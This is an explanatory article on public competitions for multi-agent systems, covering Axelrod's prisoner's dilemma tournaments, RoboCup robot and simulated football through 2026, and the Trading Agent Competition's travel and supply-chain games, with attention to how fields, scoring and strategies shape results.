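# Public competitions for evaluating cooperative and multi-agent AI systems

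## What is a multi-agent competition?

A multi-agent competition is a contest in which anyone may enter a program or robot and each entry's score depends on the other agents it meets. An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings and chooses its actions without human control during play. In the best-known early contests, around 1980, short programs played a game with two possible moves. Organisers have since held competitions in robot football, simulated markets and negotiation, and more recently in group dilemmas that learning agents and language models play with one another.

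In many computing contests, the organisers score each program alone, so an extra entrant doesn't change anyone else's score. Stone (2003), in *Multiagent Competitions and Research*, gives two examples: the Loebner competition, in which judges rate how human a program's conversation seems, and a competition for planning software. In a rock-paper-scissors tournament, another of Stone's examples, a program's score also depends on the other entrants. A program that always plays rock beats every program that always plays scissors and loses to every program that always plays paper. The set of agents that an entry meets in a contest is usually called the field.

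Rock-paper-scissors is a game of pure conflict, since one side's win is the other's loss. Contests about cooperation need a mixed-motive setting, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two firms negotiating a contract both want a deal, but each wants terms that favor itself. In such a setting, it makes sense to measure both how well an agent did for itself and how well everyone did. The second measure is called social welfare, and its simplest version is the sum of all the agents' returns.

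### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard small model of a mixed-motive setting is the prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, introduces it with two countries that have put up trade barriers. Both would gain if both sets of barriers came down, but whatever one country does, the other is better off keeping its own. In the game, each of two players chooses to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. These are the payoffs that Axelrod used:

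| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3 each | 0 to the first, 5 to the second |
| First player defects | 5 to the first, 0 to the second | 1 each |

If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 5 points and cooperating scores 3. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defecting is therefore better for each player whatever the other does, but when both defect they get 1 point each instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating. Social welfare, the sum of the two scores, is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one exploits the other, and 2 when both defect. If exploitation also produced a total of 6, the players could do just as well by taking turns exploiting each other, and there would be no particular reason to want mutual cooperation.

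Repeating the prisoner's dilemma with the same partner can give players a reason to cooperate, because each can respond to a defection in later rounds. In theory, this doesn't help if both players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the final round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. This argument fails when the players don't know how many rounds they will play. Axelrod shows that in this case no single strategy is best against every opponent, which is why a tournament seemed a sensible way to study the game.

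### How the field picks the winner

A small tournament with three programs shows how a multi-agent competition works. One program always defects, one always cooperates, and the third plays tit for tat. Tit for tat cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. Each program plays ten rounds against each of the others, but not against a copy of itself, and the program with the highest total score wins.

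When the defector plays tit for tat, it scores 5 points in the first round. Both then defect for the remaining nine rounds and score 1 point each per round, so the defector wins 14 to 9. Against the program that always cooperates, the defector scores 5 points in all ten rounds. When the two cooperative programs play each other, each scores 3 points a round.

| Entry | Against always-defect | Against tit for tat | Against always-cooperate | Total |
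|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | – | 14 | 50 | 64 |
| Tit for tat | 9 | – | 30 | 39 |
| Always-cooperate | 0 | 30 | – | 30 |

The defector wins easily. But it comes last under the same rules if the field is three copies of tit for tat and one defector. Each tit for tat earns 30 points against each of the other two and 9 against the defector, for a total of 69. The defector earns 14 points against each tit for tat, for a total of 42.

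The programs played the same way in both tournaments, but in the second the defector lost its main source of points. In the first, it scored 50 of its 64 points against the one opponent that never retaliated. Without that opponent, two copies of tit for tat are enough to beat a defector, by 39 to 28. With that opponent in the field, it takes three copies, and the margin is only 99 to 92. Anyone who controls part of the field can therefore influence who wins, as one team of entrants did in a 2004 rerun of Axelrod's contest.

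The totals are also a poor measure of social welfare. The match between the defector and the unconditional cooperator produced 50 of a possible 60 points, but the defector got all 50.

### Axelrod's tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports Axelrod's first tournament. *How to Promote Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1992) traces the idea to his reading about computer chess tournaments, which led him to invite experts to submit strategies as programs and see which did best. He recruited mainly people who knew game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, and fourteen of them sent programs. Each program played 200 moves against every other program, a copy of itself, and a program called RANDOM that cooperated half the time by chance. Axelrod ran the tournament five times to make the scores more stable. Two programs that always cooperated with each other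 would each get 600 points from a game, while two that never cooperated would each get 200.

Tit for tat, the simplest program in the contest, won with an average score of 504. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it.

Axelrod then went through the results to find out why. The top programs shared one property that the rest lacked. He called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, at least until the last couple of moves. The eight nice programs took the first eight places with averages between 472 and 504, and the best of the others averaged 401. The nice programs did well largely because there were eight of them, each scoring about 600 points with every other nice program, much as the three copies of tit for tat did in the small example.

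The order among the eight nice programs was more of an accident. A program called DOWNING tried to estimate whether its opponent was responding to it, and exploited any opponent that seemed not to be. It initially assumed that its opponent was unresponsive, so it opened every game with two defections. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015; this Rapoport is Amnon, not Anatol) reprints the full table of scores. Against DOWNING, tit for tat scored 597 points a game and the runner-up scored 601, while the other six nice programs scored between 158 and 309. Axelrod called programs like DOWNING kingmakers, since it finished tenth but did a great deal to determine who came first.

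He also found programs that would have beaten tit for tat if anyone had entered them. One was the sample program he had mailed to contestants. It played "tit for two tats", defecting only after the other player defected twice in a row.

*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second tournament. Axelrod sent the entrants a detailed analysis of the first, including the programs that would have won it. There were 62 entries from six countries, and the contestants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to professors of physics and evolutionary biology. Players no longer knew how long a game would last. Anyone could submit tit for tat, but only Anatol Rapoport did, and it won again.

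Tit for two tats also competed and came 24th. Some contestants had read the report and concluded that forgiving strategies do well. Others had concluded that if their opponents were going to be forgiving, they could gain by exploiting them. A program called TESTER defected on the first move to test the opponent's response, and if the opponent didn't retaliate, it went on to defect every other move. It never defected twice in a row, so tit for two tats never punished it. TESTER finished only 46th because most programs did punish it, but it and a few similar programs lowered the rankings of the more forgiving ones.

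Axelrod concluded that tit for tat succeeded by being "nice, retaliatory, forgiving, and clear". It never defects first, it retaliates immediately but only once for each defection, and opponents can easily understand it. Two further tests suggested that its success did not depend on the particular entries. Axelrod recomputed the second tournament with six very different mixes of opponents, and tit for tat won five and came second in the other. He also simulated a long series of future tournaments in which successful programs became more common and unsuccessful ones died out, and tit for tat led throughout. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about two hundred generations and then went extinct along with the programs it had been exploiting.

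Tit for tat's success in Axelrod's second tournament depended partly on which programs it played against. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 replays of the tournament using the original code, with fresh random numbers each time. Tit for tat won about 63% of them, and a more elaborate relative of it by Otto Borufsen, third in 1980, won about 31%. The historical result was therefore the most likely one, but far from certain. Knight and colleagues then added 209 strategies that other people had written or computers had evolved since, for a field of 272. Borufsen's program was now the best of the original entries, in 16th place, and tit for tat ranked lower. Knight and colleagues think the original field was unusually favorable to tit for tat. Its programs cooperated on about three moves in four, partly because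 many entrants had read the report on the first tournament and built programs to cooperate with strategies like tit for tat.

The method of choosing a winner from the scores also mattered. Rapoport and colleagues used the scores from the first tournament to work out what would have happened if the programs had been split into three groups of five, with a final between the group winners. Across all possible ways of drawing the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time and the original runner-up won 30%, but the eight nice programs together won 99.7%. On this evidence, Axelrod's finding about niceness is much more robust than his finding about tit for tat.

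Their other test is less persuasive. They ranked the programs by matches won, as most sports do, and tit for tat came last because it can never finish a match ahead of its opponent. But counting wins turns a mixed-motive game into one of pure conflict, so the ranking no longer measures cooperation. In one game that Axelrod prints, a program called JOSS defected a couple of times without provocation and beat tit for tat by 241 to 236. Ranking by wins counts this as a success for JOSS, although each program would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

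A simple program also did well in a tournament that the Santa Fe Institute held in 1990 and 1991, where programs traded in a double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers both name prices. *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) found that a rule of thumb clearly outperformed entries with elaborate forecasting and learning. Miller, Palmer and Rust also report that trading typically captured nearly all the available gains, which is a result about social welfare rather than any one entrant.

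### Partners and situations an agent has not met

The fate of tit for two tats points to a problem with drawing general lessons from a contest. It was the right program for the first field, but people could know that only because they had seen that field. Designers of later contests have therefore cared a lot about what entrants see in advance.

A zero-shot test puts an agent with partners or in situations it has never met, with no practice on them. A held-out scenario is a test situation that entrants could not see while building their agents. Axelrod's programs met each other zero-shot in that none had practised against the rest, though by the second round entrants could guess a lot about which programs would be there. Held-out scenarios give organisers more control, because they can write the background agents themselves and decide which kinds of partner an entry has to cope with. This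 makes the result depend less on which other programs happen to enter, but it also makes the result depend on the organisers' choice of partners.

### What a contest is for

People hold these competitions for at least three reasons, and a contest that serves one of them may do little for the others.

Axelrod's first aim was to find the best entry. A ranking is enough for that, as long as "best" is understood to mean best among the programs entered, under the scoring used. Researchers have since devised ranking methods that depend less on which programs enter. Even a perfect ranking, however, does not show how good the winner is, because the best of fourteen programs may still be poor.

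A contest can also draw people to a problem. Axelrod's second tournament had more than four times as many entries as his first, many from people with no background in game theory. Stone, who has organised competitions and won several, considers this very important. In his experience, a contest inspires research, brings in students, and sets a deadline for getting a complete system to work. A contest can have these benefits even if its final ranking is inaccurate.

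Measuring a capability is the most demanding of the three. Showing that an agent cooperates well requires a score that would hold up with other partners and in other settings, and a way to tell which part of the agent produced it. A win provides neither. Two entries usually differ in dozens of ways, so the result of a match between them can't be attributed to any single technique. Stone ran separate controlled experiments to test his teams' methods, and did not offer the teams' victories as evidence for them.

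## How does robot football test teamwork?

RoboCup is an annual robot competition, centred on football, that researchers set up to encourage work on cooperation between autonomous agents. Its long-term aim is a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human world champions by 2050. RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) traces that goal to 1997, the year the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The founders wanted a challenge that combined artificial intelligence with a physical body.

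Behnke writes in *Robot Competitions* that football was preferred to chess because several players on the same side have to cooperate while the situation keeps changing. Stone describes what makes this hard. A player sees only part of the pitch at any moment, its sensors are noisy, its movements don't come out exactly as intended, and it has few chances to communicate. It has to act in real time, and it can't wait for a new sensor reading before every move because readings don't arrive in step with its chances to act. It also has to deal with teammates and opponents at once.

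Robot football tests a different kind of cooperation from Axelrod's tournaments. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating takes no skill, and the hard part is deciding whether to do it. In football, the two teams have directly opposed interests, but players on the same team share a goal, so they don't have to decide whether to trust each other. The same people also usually program the whole team and can settle in advance who does what. An ordinary RoboCup match therefore tests coordination among agents with a common goal and a common designer. Testing coordination among unfamiliar teammates requires a different format, such as the drop-in games with mixed teams that RoboCup organisers later held.

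The first RoboCup, in Nagoya in August 1997, had 35 teams from 12 countries, and the third, in 1999, had 90 from 30. Behnke counts 440 teams from 36 countries in 2006, when the event also included contests for rescue robots, household robots and young researchers. Recent events have had fewer teams. For 2025, the German science news service idw (2025) reports 250 teams from 37 countries, while TU Dortmund University (2025) reports more than 250 from 40. Tsinghua University (2026) reports 364 teams from 45 countries and regions in 2026.

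### One cycle of a simulated match

The 2D simulation league, one of the oldest, uses no robots. Two teams of eleven simulated players compete on a flat virtual pitch. In the setup described in RoboCup Soccer Simulator's *Overview*, a central server runs the match, and each player is a separate program that connects to it over a network. Each team can add a twelfth program as its coach. A half lasts 3,000 cycles, or about five minutes. Teams may build their players however they like, but a player whose command arrives too late for a cycle misses its chance to act in that cycle.

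*Soccer Server* (2024), the server section of the RoboCup Soccer Simulator manual, describes a simulation that runs in cycles of a tenth of a second. The server tells each player what it sees, what it hears, and the state of its own body, such as its speed and remaining stamina.

In the default mode, a player has to trade a wide view against frequent updates:

| View | Angle | New picture |
|---|---|---|
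| Narrow | 60 degrees | every cycle |
| Normal | 120 degrees | every second cycle |
| Wide | 180 degrees | every third cycle |

The server also rounds the distances a player sees, more coarsely for objects farther away, so the error can reach about 10 metres at a distance of 100 metres but stays below 1 metre within 10 metres. A player can always read another player's shirt number within 20 metres and never beyond 40, and the chance falls steadily in between. During a normal match, these messages don't include the player's own coordinates, so it has to work them out from the lines and the 55 markers, most of which are around the edge of the pitch.

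The player then sends back commands to dash, turn, kick or tackle, and the goalkeeper can also catch the ball. A player can't dash and turn in the same cycle, but it can turn its neck while doing either. The server adds random error to movements and kicks, and weakens a kick by up to half if the ball is behind the player and at the edge of its reach.

Limited stamina forces a team to share the running. A forward dash at full power uses 100 units. A player starts each half with 8,000 units and can recover at most another 130,600, so it can make roughly 1,400 such dashes in a half of 3,000 cycles. If every player chases the ball, they all tire and nobody covers the rest of the pitch.

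Players can also talk, in messages of up to ten characters. These carry 50 metres, so a striker near the opponents' goal can't hear its own goalkeeper. Opponents within range can hear them too. According to the manual's explanation, a player can hear at most one message from each team every second cycle, but the settings it lists work out at one every cycle. If several teammates speak at once, the server picks one message at random, unless the listener has chosen a particular teammate to hear. Each player has a separate hearing limit for each team, so a team can't block its opponents' messages by sending many of its own.

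A long pass shows how these limits combine. Suppose a midfielder wants to reach a striker 34 metres ahead. The midfielder can see that a teammate is there, but it has only about a 30% chance of reading the shirt number, and its estimate of the distance is rough. It can announce the pass in ten characters, but the striker may hear another teammate instead. Even a perfect kick takes 18 cycles, or nearly two seconds, to carry the ball that far, and everyone keeps moving in the meantime. The pass works only if both players expect the striker to run to the same place, and they may have to form that expectation without communicating.

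Choosing the players is another team decision. At the start of a match, the server generates 18 types of player with different strengths, and both teams choose from the same set. A type with a longer reach, for instance, may kick less accurately. Each type except the default can appear only once in a team. The types change from match to match, so a team can't settle on a line-up beforehand.

The server enforces most of the rules, including offside. A human referee can also stop play for fouls such as obstruction, which depend on the player's intent, because the software cannot judge intent reliably.

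### The tournament and the shared code

To enter the 2026 2D tournament, a team had to submit a short paper on its research and recordings of matches against two of the previous year's top four. Experts reviewed both. The top four of 2025 (HELIOS, YuShan, FRA-UNIted and RobôCIn) qualified automatically once they had submitted their own material. RoboCup's call for entries divides the tournament into seeding rounds, qualification rounds and a final ladder. Teams didn't have to travel to South Korea, but *Qualification results* (Nakashima and Lopes, 2026) required remote entrants to be online throughout.

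The format of the opening groups can vary from year to year. RoboCup (2023) put the top four teams from 2022 into separate groups and drew the other nine at random, which kept the top four from eliminating one another early. HELIOS and YuShan finished in the top four in both 2022 and 2025, which suggests that the results are not just luck.

In Stone's experience, RoboCup teams tend to meet each year's opponents for the first time at the event, although they share a lot of technology between events. The current organisers also publish the previous year's top programs for download, so an entrant can practise against last year's HELIOS but not the version it will face.

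This exchange of technology changed what teams competed on. Stone recalls that the 1997 simulation title went to the team with the best low-level sensing and acting, such as tracking the ball and kicking it cleanly. By 1998, several teams had similar low-level abilities. Stone argues that repeated contests tend to have this effect because once a good solution to a low-level problem is known, other teams adopt it, and the remaining differences lie in more general matters such as strategy.

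Teams can now start from "base code", an existing program that handles much of the routine work. The 2026 call requires each team to name its base code and explain what it has changed. If a team uses outside work without saying so, the organisers ban its members for that year and the next.

Shared code lets new teams spend their time on teamwork, but it also makes the ranking harder to interpret. A team may finish above another because it chose a better base, and the final table doesn't separate the effect of the base from that of the team's own additions. A series of matches against the unmodified base code would give a much better idea of how much the additions help. Shared code probably also makes the field less varied, since programs built on the same base are likely to share some behaviours and weaknesses.

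### What the other leagues isolate

The leagues simplify different parts of the problem. Behnke's survey from 2006 shows where the effort went in each:

| League | What the organisers fix or simplify | What teams mainly worked on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Bodies and physics are software | Team play and learning |
| Small wheeled robots | Cameras above the pitch observe the robots | Building robots, basic ball skills |
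| Standard platform | Every team uses the same robot | Perception and control software |
| Humanoid | The robot must have a human-like body and walk on two legs | Robot design, walking, perception |

In 2006 the standard robot was Sony's Aibo dog. Stone notes that the small wheeled league also allowed one computer to control all five robots on a team. This removes most of the problem of partial views, and the robots don't have to reach agreement among themselves. Even impressive passing in that league can therefore be little evidence of how separate agents coordinate.

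Behnke found that team-play methods that were developed in the simplified leagues spread to the physical ones as teams got better at building robots that could walk, see and handle a ball. The rules also moved closer to those of human football as the robots improved. The humanoid league began in 2002 with much simpler tasks and held its first two-a-side games in 2005.

### Why goals don't measure teamwork

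Behnke regards the number of goals as an objective measure of performance, and for comparing whole teams it is. But a win doesn't show which part of a team was responsible for it, and goals depend on more than teamwork. Faster players can make up for poor passing, and a team that passes well can still fail to score if its striker can't shoot.

Kaminka (2000), in *The RoboCup-98 Teamwork Evaluation Session*, tried to compare the teamwork of 13 teams by disabling some of their players. Early in the analysis, he found that it would be difficult to measure teamwork separately from overall performance. He cites a 1999 experiment by Tambe and colleagues that shows this difficulty especially well.

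The experiment used a simulation team called ISIS'98, which played more than 230 games against fixed opponents. Its players could communicate with one another in about half of the games but not in the rest, and everything else was meant to stay the same. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in the score, but the average time the players took to agree on a team plan differed at a significance level above 99%.

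It would be a mistake to conclude that communication was useless for winning. Football scores vary so much that a real benefit can disappear in the noise. Suppose the goal difference has a standard deviation of three goals from game to game. With 115 games for each version, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√(3²/115 + 3²/115) ≈ 0.4 goals.

An improvement of half a goal per game would then usually fail to reach statistical significance, even though it would be useful to a team. It is also possible that the players coordinated well enough by watching one another, or that faster agreement didn't matter much against those opponents. The scores are consistent with all of these explanations.

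Time to agreement is more sensitive, but it is closely tied to what the researchers changed, since players who can talk should agree sooner than players who can't. A team can also agree quickly on a bad plan, so the measure shows that communication affected coordination, but not whether the coordination was good.

Kaminka mentions other possible measures of teamwork, such as the number of passes. He also cites 1998 work in which Balch measured how much teammates differed in their behavior and found that more diverse teams tended to perform better. Each measure captures part of teamwork but could mislead if a contest rewarded it directly. For example, a team that earned points for passes could pass the ball back and forth in its own half.

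A more practical approach is to test one skill at a time. Behnke recommended adding such tests to the main contests, and some leagues have them. The Small Size League's 2025 awards include a separate prize for a passing challenge between teams (RoboCup, 2025). Such a challenge still measures robots and software together, but it leaves out much of what decides a full match.

### RoboCup in 2025 and 2026

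B-Human, a joint team of the University of Bremen and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), won the Standard Platform League at the 2025 event in Salvador, Brazil. It was the team's twelfth world title, according to DFKI's *Bremen is World Champion once again* (2025). In the Humanoid League, RoboCup's *Schedule and Results RC-HL 2025* (2025) lists Boosted HTWK, from Leipzig, as the winner among the smaller robots and Tsinghua Hephaestus, from Beijing, as the winner among the larger ones.

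The Leipzig team had bought its robots, which were made by Booster Robotics. Its students had worked with the company's robots only since April, and they won their final 11–0 in July (HTWK Leipzig, 2025). This strongly suggested that building a robot from scratch was no longer the best way to win.

For 2026, in Incheon, South Korea, the organisers merged the two leagues into a Humanoid Soccer League with three divisions based on the robots' size and weight. RoboCup's *Results 2026* (2026) gives these finals:

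| Division | Winner | Runner-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Invic | Hamburg Bit-Bots | 6–3 |
| Middle | B-Human | HTWK Robots | 6–0 |
| Large | Tsinghua Hephaestus | CAU Mountain&Sea | 6–2 |

A new league had no past results to seed teams by, so the organisers began with four or five "Swiss" rounds, in which teams mostly play others with a similar record. They then used the standings to set up a knockout stage.

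The Small division shows how unreliable a single knockout match can be. CAU Mountain&Sea, from China Agricultural University, won all five of its seeding matches, including a 7–1 win over GeoHBots and a 5–2 win over Hamburg. In the knockout stage it lost 0–3 to Hamburg and 5–6 to GeoHBots, and finished fourth. Hamburg beat Invic 2–1 in the seeding rounds but lost to them in the final. Some of these reversals may reflect changes teams made during the week. Where one team was far ahead, it won both times. B-Human beat HTWK 8–1 in the seeding rounds and 6–0 in their final, and Tsinghua beat CAU Mountain&Sea 6–2 both times.

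RoboCup also moved its 3D simulation league, whose players have jointed limbs, to a more realistic simulator called MuJoCo. In the first group stage, the German team magma beat the reigning champions, FC Portugal, 10–0, according to Offenburg University's *Team Magma Celebrates Four Easy Wins* (2026). The new simulator may have reduced the champions' lead, though one match is weak evidence.

Among the physical robots, learned controllers have replaced hand-written ones most clearly in movement. DFKI's *Germany's Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen's Robots Are World Champions* (2026) reports that every team in the Middle division used the same model of robot and motions trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. Many teams used the manufacturer's motions, but B-Human developed its own for running, shooting and standing up, which DFKI considers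 the decisive advantage. B-Human scored 73 goals in eight matches and conceded three, according to the official results. DFKI is explaining its own team's success, but if it is right, B-Human won the most one-sided title of 2026 more through movement than teamwork.

Passing mattered more in an exhibition match after the official competition, when B-Human and HTWK played eleven against eleven on a much larger pitch. It was the first such match between humanoid robots at RoboCup. B-Human won 4–0, and DFKI credits the team's passing. The federation called it a full match, but DFKI says it lasted only one half. The physical robots played in teams as large as the 2D league's, but they are still far from the 2050 goal.

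In the Large division, teams played three against three. UT Austin's team, which Stone co-leads, used one robot as goalkeeper and two as strikers (UT Austin, 2026). The robots used reinforcement learning to find the ball, move around the pitch and adapt to opponents, but the team had coded their coordination in advance. The division had grown from four teams to 22 in a year, as many groups adopted the same commercially made robot.

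UT Austin finished fourth with coordination code that had at least one basic fault. At indirect free kicks, where a player may not shoot straight at goal, the robot repeatedly tried to pass to a teammate even when it had none on the pitch.

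## What do trading-agent contests test?

The Trading Agent Competition (TAC) is a series of contests in which programs buy and sell in simulated markets. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan and Peter Wurman of North Carolina State University led the group that held the first contest in the summer of 2000. Stone, Littman and colleagues, who wrote the winning program, report in *ATTac-2000* (2011) that twenty-two agents from six countries entered.

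Unlike robot footballers, trading agents have no teammates. Trading is still a mixed-motive setting, because a sale can benefit both buyer and seller, but the contests score each entrant only on its own profit.

### The travel game

In the first contest, each agent played a travel agent with eight clients who wanted to fly to Boston and back within the same five days. Eight agents played at a time, so 64 clients needed seats and rooms. A game lasted 15 minutes in 2000 and 12 minutes in 2001. During that time the agents could bid in 28 auctions, all running at once:

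| Goods | Auctions | How a sale works |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 8: four days in each direction | Seats never run out, and the agent pays the current price at once |
| Hotel rooms | 8: two hotels, four nights | The 16 highest bids win the 16 rooms, and every winner pays the 16th-highest bid |
| Entertainment tickets | 12: three events, four days | Agents start with some tickets at random and trade them with one another |

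An agent earned nothing for a client unless it put together a complete trip, with a flight each way and a room in the same hotel every night. For a complete trip, the client's utility was

utility = 1000 − travel penalty + hotel bonus + fun bonus.

The travel penalty is 100 for each day that the client's arrival or departure is off from the preferred date. The hotel bonus is the extra value, between 50 and 150, that the client places on the better hotel, and it is zero if the client stays in the cheaper one. The fun bonus is the total value the client places on its tickets, from 0 to 200 each, with at most one ticket a day and one of each kind. The agent's score is the sum of its clients' utilities minus everything it spent.

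Stone gives the details of one agent's clients in a sample game. Client 2 wanted to arrive on day 1 and leave on day 3. It valued the better hotel at 125 and a baseball ticket at 113. The agent provided both but sent the client home on day 2, so its utility was

1000 − 100 + 125 + 113 = 1138.

Leaving early lost 100 points but saved a second night's hotel bill. Client 2 valued the symphony at 124 and baseball at 113, but the agent gave a symphony ticket for that day to client 5, who valued the symphony at 135 and baseball at only 12. With one ticket of each kind to share between them, this assignment is worth 248 points and the reverse is worth 136. An agent has to weigh such choices across all eight clients, and the best answer can change whenever a price changes.

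This part of the problem was manageable. ATTac-2000 used integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices, and usually found the answer in under a second. Even a much cruder method, which served the clients one at a time in 100 random orders and kept the best result, averaged 99.5% of the best possible value in trial games.

ATTac-2000 had trouble getting its bids in on time. Flight prices in 2000 were as likely to fall as to rise, so the program waited until near the end of the game to buy. In the preliminary round it started buying with 50 seconds left. When the server was slow, the program sometimes bought the flights and then missed the hotel auctions, which left it with tickets it couldn't use. It finished seven of its 88 preliminary games with a negative score, and Stone and colleagues blame its bad games largely on this problem. They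 fixed it by having the program measure the server's delay and start buying earlier when necessary.

### The spread of high bidding

Hotel room prices were the hardest to predict because they depended on the other seven agents. An agent couldn't resell a client's flights, and missing a room for even one night made the whole trip worthless, so a missing room was often worth more than $1,000 at the end of the game. Since winners paid only the 16th-highest bid, an agent could bid $1,000, be almost certain of the room, and usually pay far less.

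This works only while few agents do it. Suppose three agents each need six rooms in the same hotel on the same night, and all bid $1,000 for each room. There are 18 bids for 16 rooms, so the 16th-highest bid is $1,000. The agents pay the full $1,000 per room, and two clients still have no room.

Each agent played about 80 games in the preliminary round, so designers had plenty of time to see what worked for others. Stone reports that 14% of agents used high bidding during qualifying and 58% used it by the finals. These figures probably represent 3 of the 22 entrants and 7 of the 12 that advanced to the last rounds in Boston. As the strategy spread, many agents got negative scores in games where room prices rose sharply in the last moments.

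ATTac-2000 also bid high, but it predicted the price of each kind of room from the closing prices of earlier games and planned trips that avoided the expensive rooms. Before each game, it downloaded the list of participants to count the known high bidders, which some people at the competition thought unethical. Prices stayed surprisingly low in the early games of the final rounds. In the last two games, some popular rooms sold for more than $400, and ATTac-2000 avoided them better than its closest rivals did.

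It won with an average of 3,398 points over 13 games, against 3,283 for RoxyBot, from Brown University and NASA. The 115-point gap is too small to show which agent was better. Its standard error is about 195 points, based on the variation in each agent's scores and treating the two agents' scores as independent.

Stone and colleagues' controlled games are better evidence. They ran ATTac-2000 against altered copies of itself, some of which bid high without predicting prices. Against seven of these high bidders, ATTac-2000 scored about 9,500 points more than they did on average, mainly because they kept buying extremely expensive rooms. With only two in the game, its lead over them was 209 points, which was not statistically significant. Predicting prices therefore helped a great deal when prices rose sharply and didn't seem to hurt when they stayed low.

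But the method depends on other agents not using it. Stone and colleagues expected eight copies of ATTac-2000 to do very badly together, because they would all favor the same rooms and push up the price. The second- and third-placed agents instead protected themselves by not bidding for too many rooms of any one kind. This puts an agent at a disadvantage when prices stay low, but it still works if every agent does it. The runners-up therefore probably had the better strategy for a market in which all agents behave alike, even though ATTac-2000's was better for winning that tournament.

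In 2001, the organisers began closing one randomly chosen hotel auction each minute from the fourth to the eleventh, instead of leaving them all open until the end. Agents could no longer save all their room bids for the last moment, and had to commit to some rooms before knowing the prices of the others. Stone presents the change as a way to help newcomers, since experienced entrants also had to rethink their programs, rather than as a direct response to high bidding. Flight prices also tended to rise under the new rules, so waiting to buy flights usually meant paying more.

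### The supply-chain game and the day-0 race

In 2003, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Swedish Institute of Computer Science added a game about manufacturing. Six agents each ran a company that assembled personal computers. The game lasted 220 simulated days of 15 seconds each. A computer needed a processor, a motherboard, memory and a hard disk, which the agents bought from eight suppliers. Each day an agent requested quotes for parts, accepted or declined offers, scheduled its factory, shipped finished machines, and bid for customers' orders. The agent with the most money at the end won, and leftover stock did not count.

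The suppliers' prices rose as their order books filled:

price = list price × (1 − ½ × free capacity ÷ normal capacity),

where capacity means what the supplier could make by the delivery date. On the first day, day 0, all of this capacity was free, so every part cost half its list price. It would never be cheaper. Customers' price limits, meanwhile, ranged from 75% to 125% of the total list price of a computer's parts. For a computer with parts listed at $1,000, an agent could buy the parts on day 0 for $500, and even the least generous customer would pay up to $750.

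Each agent therefore had a strong incentive to buy most of a year's parts on day 0. If all six did so, they committed to huge stocks before customer demand was known. When demand turned out to be low, they had already paid for the parts and could only build computers and sell them for whatever they could get. It was also hard for an agent to hold back, because the others' early orders used up the suppliers' capacity and made parts more expensive later.

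*Strategic Interactions in the TAC 2003 Supply Chain Tournament*, by Estelle, Vorobeychik and colleagues, who designed the University of Michigan's entry, Deep Maize, traces how heavy ordering on day 0 spread through the contest. In its first qualifying game, the University of Texas agent TacTex asked every supplier for 8,000 of each part. By the second seeding round, most agents were ordering heavily on day 0, including all nine that placed above Deep Maize. Nobody mentioned the tactic on the contest's message boards, perhaps because it was too valuable to share. The journal version, *Strategic Interactions in a Supply Chain Game* (Wellman, Estelle and colleagues, 2005), describes the field as heading for a "mutually unprofitable equilibrium", in which everyone loses money but nobody can do better by changing strategy alone.

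The Michigan team responded by having its agent, Deep Maize, block the other agents' orders. Each supplier handled requests one at a time and, for every offer it made, reserved capacity until the next day. On day 0, Deep Maize asked each supplier for 85,000 of each part, or about 170 days' production, for delivery by day 30. The supplier couldn't make that many in time, so it offered either a partial delivery by day 30 or the full order much later, and reserved capacity for both. Rivals whose requests came up afterwards got no useful offers. The next day, Deep Maize accepted the partial delivery, which was at most 14,000 parts, and declined the full order.

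The game's designers had foreseen this trick, so suppliers gave lower priority to agents that declined offers. The Michigan team decided the trick was worth the penalty, since most rivals were concentrating on day 0.

Deep Maize first used the blocking tactic in the second round of semi-finals. Agents in its heat made an average profit of $7.0 million, while those in the other heat lost an average of $17.5 million. The comparison is rough because the heats had different agents and levels of demand. Over all the semi-final and final games, agents averaged a profit of $4.0 million with blocking and a loss of $4.0 million without it, a difference that was only marginally significant. Deep Maize finished second in the final, behind RedAgent from McGill University, which bought parts throughout the game and so didn't depend much on its day-0 orders.

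To isolate the effect of early ordering, Estelle and colleagues ran games among versions of Deep Maize that differed only in how they ordered on day 0. Without blocking, each additional agent that ordered aggressively reduced the group's total profit by an average of $20.9 million. Even so, the stable mix was four aggressive agents and two restrained ones. The ordering race was not quite a prisoner's dilemma, because once four agents ordered aggressively, the other two did better by holding back.

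They also calculated the results if every agent chose between the two ways of ordering with the same stable probabilities. Without a blocking agent, each would lose an average of $9.6 million. With one, the ordinary agents would make either $5.9 million or $7.0 million. These figures come from versions of a single team's program and may not hold for a more varied field, but the effect is in the same direction as in the tournament.

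The trend in the tournament results suggests that blocking reduced profits when demand was very high, since the large stocks would then have been useful. Deep Maize's designers also had a reason of their own to stop the race. They had built their agent to respond to changes in demand, which is no advantage if everyone buys the year's parts on the first day.

### Attempts to fix the rules

For 2004, the organisers changed the suppliers' price formula, divided the customers into market segments, and charged agents for storage. When agents kept ordering heavily in the qualifying round, the organisers raised the storage charge fivefold. Kiekintveld, Vorobeychik and Wellman found in *An Analysis of the 2004 Supply Chain Management Trading Agent Competition* that day-0 orders still rose 14% from 2003, not counting games in which an agent blocked the others.

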